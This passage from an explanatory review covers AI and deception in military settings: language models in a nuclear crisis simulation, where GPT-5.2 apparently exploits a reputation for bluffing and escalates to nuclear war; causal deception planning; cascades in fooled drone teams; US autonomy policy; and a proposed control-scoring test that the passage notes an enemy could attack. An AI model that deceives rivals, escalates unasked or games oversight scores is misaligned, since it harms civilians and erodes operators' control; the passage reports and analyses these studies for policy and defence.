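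The models usually predicted each other fairly well, but they made some serious mistakes near deadlines. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against the other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight. In one of these games, it had built up a record of threatening more than it did. On the last turn, Gemini cited that record and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war. (Some of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text makes clear that it didn't.)

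Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation, but leaves open whether it did so intentionally. GPT-5.2's signal on the last turn was honest, because it announced the nuclear campaign it chose. That signal couldn't help Gemini, because each side saw the other's signal only after both had acted. Gemini relied instead on GPT-5.2's record, much as the students trusted an AI adviser that had been right four times. In another game, GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than announced to "poor self-calibration", but Payne thinks Claude did it deliberately.

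The simulation shows that these models can send misleading signals and draw the wrong lesson from a rival's record, but not how often they would do so as advisers to a real government. Whichever side escalated further gained territory, so the rules penalized restraint. The instructions described one of the leaders as cunning and unpredictable, and the models had to give a signal separately from an action, so Payne's claim that the deception was spontaneous seems overstated. However, each model kept its own style when it played the other leader, which suggests that the instructions don't fully explain its behavior. There were only 21 games and no human players for comparison, and the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without. All three models now have successors.

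### Planning against a liar

A machine could also plan for deception explicitly, instead of picking up an opponent's habits as it goes. Fritzen, Forney and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios*, propose a way to do this. The researchers work at Loyola Marymount University and the US Army's research laboratory. Their *Adversarial Causal Decision Network* is a map of which facts cause which others, what each player wants, and what each player can do to each fact. A player may be able to:

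- investigate a fact, which reveals its value;
- intervene, which changes it;
- misinform, which leaves the fact alone but changes what another player will see when investigating it.

One example is Mafia, a party game in which a few players secretly belong to the mafia and the others try to vote them out. One player, the Detective, can learn other players' roles. Any player can falsely claim to be the Detective. A program that has learned to associate confident claims with real Detectives will mistake a confident liar for the Detective. A program with a causal model instead checks which roles would give a player a reason to make the claim. Even a player outside the mafia might lie to protect the real Detective.

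Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose there are ten players, including one Detective and two mafia members. The Detective always claims the role when asked, a mafia member does so half the time, and the others never do. The chance that a player who makes the claim is the Detective is

(0.1 × 1) ÷ (0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 50%

The claim raises the probability of "Detective" from 10% to 50%, but it also raises the probability of "mafia" from 20% to 50%. A program trained only on games with honest players would assign "Detective" a probability of 100%.

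This is the same correction as in the forged truck request. Fritzen and colleagues add a method for choosing the next move. In their simplest network, neither player can change fact A, both can change fact B, and the best choice for B may depend on A. The best opening move may therefore be to investigate A or to plant a false value for the opponent to find. Their program searches through sequences of moves and keeps a separate record of what each player knows. It doesn't require the players' goals to be directly opposed, so it can also handle players whose goals merely differ.

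The paper proposes the method but reports no experiments. The search grows quickly, since ten possible moves per turn produce ten billion sequences after ten turns. The designer also has to know in advance which facts an opponent can falsify, because the program will treat any opponent-controlled source the designer overlooks as completely reliable. In the model, investigating a falsified fact always returns the planted value, so checking the same source again is as useless as the repeated reviews of the Minab file.

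### Small errors in a team of machines

Deception may be more damaging when machines rely on each other. In *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, Imani and Lan (2026) argue that small, coordinated manipulations of what drones in a team see and tell each other can compound from one decision to the next. The team may then fail suddenly even though no drone has visibly malfunctioned. This is a position paper, but the *information cascade*, a standard model from economics, shows how such a failure could happen.

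Suppose ten drones take turns announcing whether there are tanks in a wood. Each sensor is right 80% of the time, and tanks are as likely as no tanks to begin with. There are no tanks, but an enemy has fooled the first two drones, which both announce "tanks". The third drone's sensor finds no tanks. By Bayes' rule, two reports for and one against still make tanks four times as likely as no tanks, so it announces "tanks" too. It would have done so whatever its sensor showed, so its announcement gives the fourth drone no new evidence. The fourth and every later drone are therefore in the same position as the third, and all ten announce "tanks".

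If the other eight sensors all read correctly, the ten readings together make "no tanks" about 4,000 times as likely as "tanks". The enemy succeeded by fooling two of the ten drones, even though every drone reasoned correctly from its assumptions. The drones could prevent this error by sharing their raw readings instead of their conclusions, but that takes more communication, which the enemy can jam. A supervisor who sees ten drones agree would also have little reason to suspect a problem.

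### What the US directive covers

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It assigns responsibility for developing and using autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, and sets requirements for such weapons. The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Michael Horowitz, co-author of the aircraft-identification studies and then a Pentagon official (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2023).

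Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive covers a missile that selects its own target, but not a program that reads intelligence and gives an officer a ranked list of targets. They think policymakers have neglected these programs because a human still makes the final decision. They consider this a mistake because the program shapes the options before the human sees them. The radiologists who became much less accurate after wrong suggestions are good evidence for their view.

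Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn about poisoned training data, false sensor readings and hidden triggers. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision-support systems, name a person accountable for each engagement, and test the systems in realistic simulated battles. They also want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at every stage, which would be a heavy burden at the pace of the Iran campaign.

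*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update to the policy within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS also discusses what it would take to treat a whole "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to attacking it) as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

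Some members of Congress want to regulate decision-support systems too. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a Hudson Institute researcher connects the proposal to the systems' use in planning strikes on Iran. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes Senator Ruben Gallego, who worries that the Pentagon will move too fast and take humans out of the decision.

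### Testing whether an agent understands its orders

Rules that require testing need a test. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes one for agents that receive orders in ordinary language. Even when an order is genuine, false information can change what the agent takes it to mean. The test works like this:

1. Military operators write typical orders and record exactly what they mean by each.
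2. A team of testers prepares false intelligence, fake sensor data and hidden instructions that might change how the agent reads the order.
3. The agent receives each order with and without the false material.
4. Evaluators work out how the agent understood the order from its actions and, if possible, its recorded reasoning. They then compare this with the intended meaning.

The difference between the intended and actual meaning is a number d between 0 and 1. For N orders, the *Interpretive Alignment Score* is

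score = 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) ÷ N

A perfect score is 1, and the agency buying the system sets the minimum. Like an average attack success rate, this average can hide a dangerous failure, since an agent that completely misreads one order in a hundred can still score 0.99. Sahoo also does not specify how to measure the distance between two meanings, which matters because "fire after confirmation" and "fire" are similar as text, but confusing them could kill people.

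Sahoo combines this score with five others that track the agents during a mission. The overall score is the lowest of the six, and as it falls, software outside the agents restricts what they can do. Sahoo illustrates this with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. The table leaves out two scores that never determine the result.

| Minute | Event | Understands orders | Obeys corrections | Agrees with operator | Allowance left for irreversible actions | Overall |
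|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mission starts | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 23 | False sensor data fools three drones | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 28 | One drone only partly obeys a correction | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 33 | Commander resets that drone's beliefs | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 45 | Commander checks all the drones | – | – | – | – | 0.86 |

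The score for understanding orders hardly changes, even in Sahoo's own example. The gap between the drones' beliefs and the operator's reveals the deception, but only because the operator doubts the false target. If the same data had fooled the operator too, the gap would have been close to zero and the score would have stayed high. If only the operator had been fooled, the system would have lowered the score of the drones that were right, and the commander might have reset the drones' beliefs to the wrong ones.

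The final score of 0.86 also needs an explanation. The allowance for irreversible actions had fallen to 0.71 and doesn't recover by itself, so the overall score can't rise above 0.71 unless the commander grants a larger allowance, which the scenario doesn't mention.

Sahoo acknowledges that an enemy could attack the scoring system, for instance by feeding the drones strange data until the software restricts them. As with jamming approvals in the off-switch game, the enemy gains by making the machine do less. Sahoo tested no real drones or agents, and the scores and thresholds still need calibration. The proposal is useful mainly because it specifies what a buyer could measure, which a general demand for "human control" does not.

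### Fooled machines and fooled humans

Because an enemy can fool AI, one option is to keep it out of targeting. The attacks on KataGo support this option, since three kinds of defense failed to stop them. Ordinary tests can also miss a hidden trigger. A government could apply the restriction to all targeting or only to weapons that act without a human. Anthropic took the narrower position early in 2026, when it rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* in Arms Control Today.

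Others would field AI after thorough testing, because enemies can fool humans too. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, finds that military AI creates no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability. She considers humans more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power. Her study relied on documents, interviews, a workshop and scenarios, so this is expert judgement rather than a measured comparison. Two incidents offer some support for her view. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner even though their combat system gave them correct data, and the officers behind the Minab strike relied on a false record, apparently without using AI.

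A recognition program that makes fewer mistakes than human analysts can still be easier to fool on a large scale, because every copy makes the same mistakes. Suppose the program mistakes 5% of decoy designs for real targets, and the average analyst mistakes 10%. The program does better in a test with randomly chosen decoys, but an enemy who finds one design that fools it can use that design against every copy. If each analyst is fooled by a different 10%, no single design will fool many of them. This advantage shrinks if the analysts all had the same training or expect the same attack, and it disappears if they simply approve the program's recommendations.

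A fair test would therefore compare the analysts, the program, and the two working together after an attacker has had time to study each, rather than relying only on average accuracy on ordinary images.

The harm an enemy can do by fooling a program may depend partly on the program's job. A program that proposes targets can cause a strike on civilians when it is fooled. One that only looks for reasons not to strike, such as a directory listing that identifies a building as a school, can't add a target to the list. If analysts don't relax their own checks because of it, an enemy who fools it can at most protect a legitimate target.
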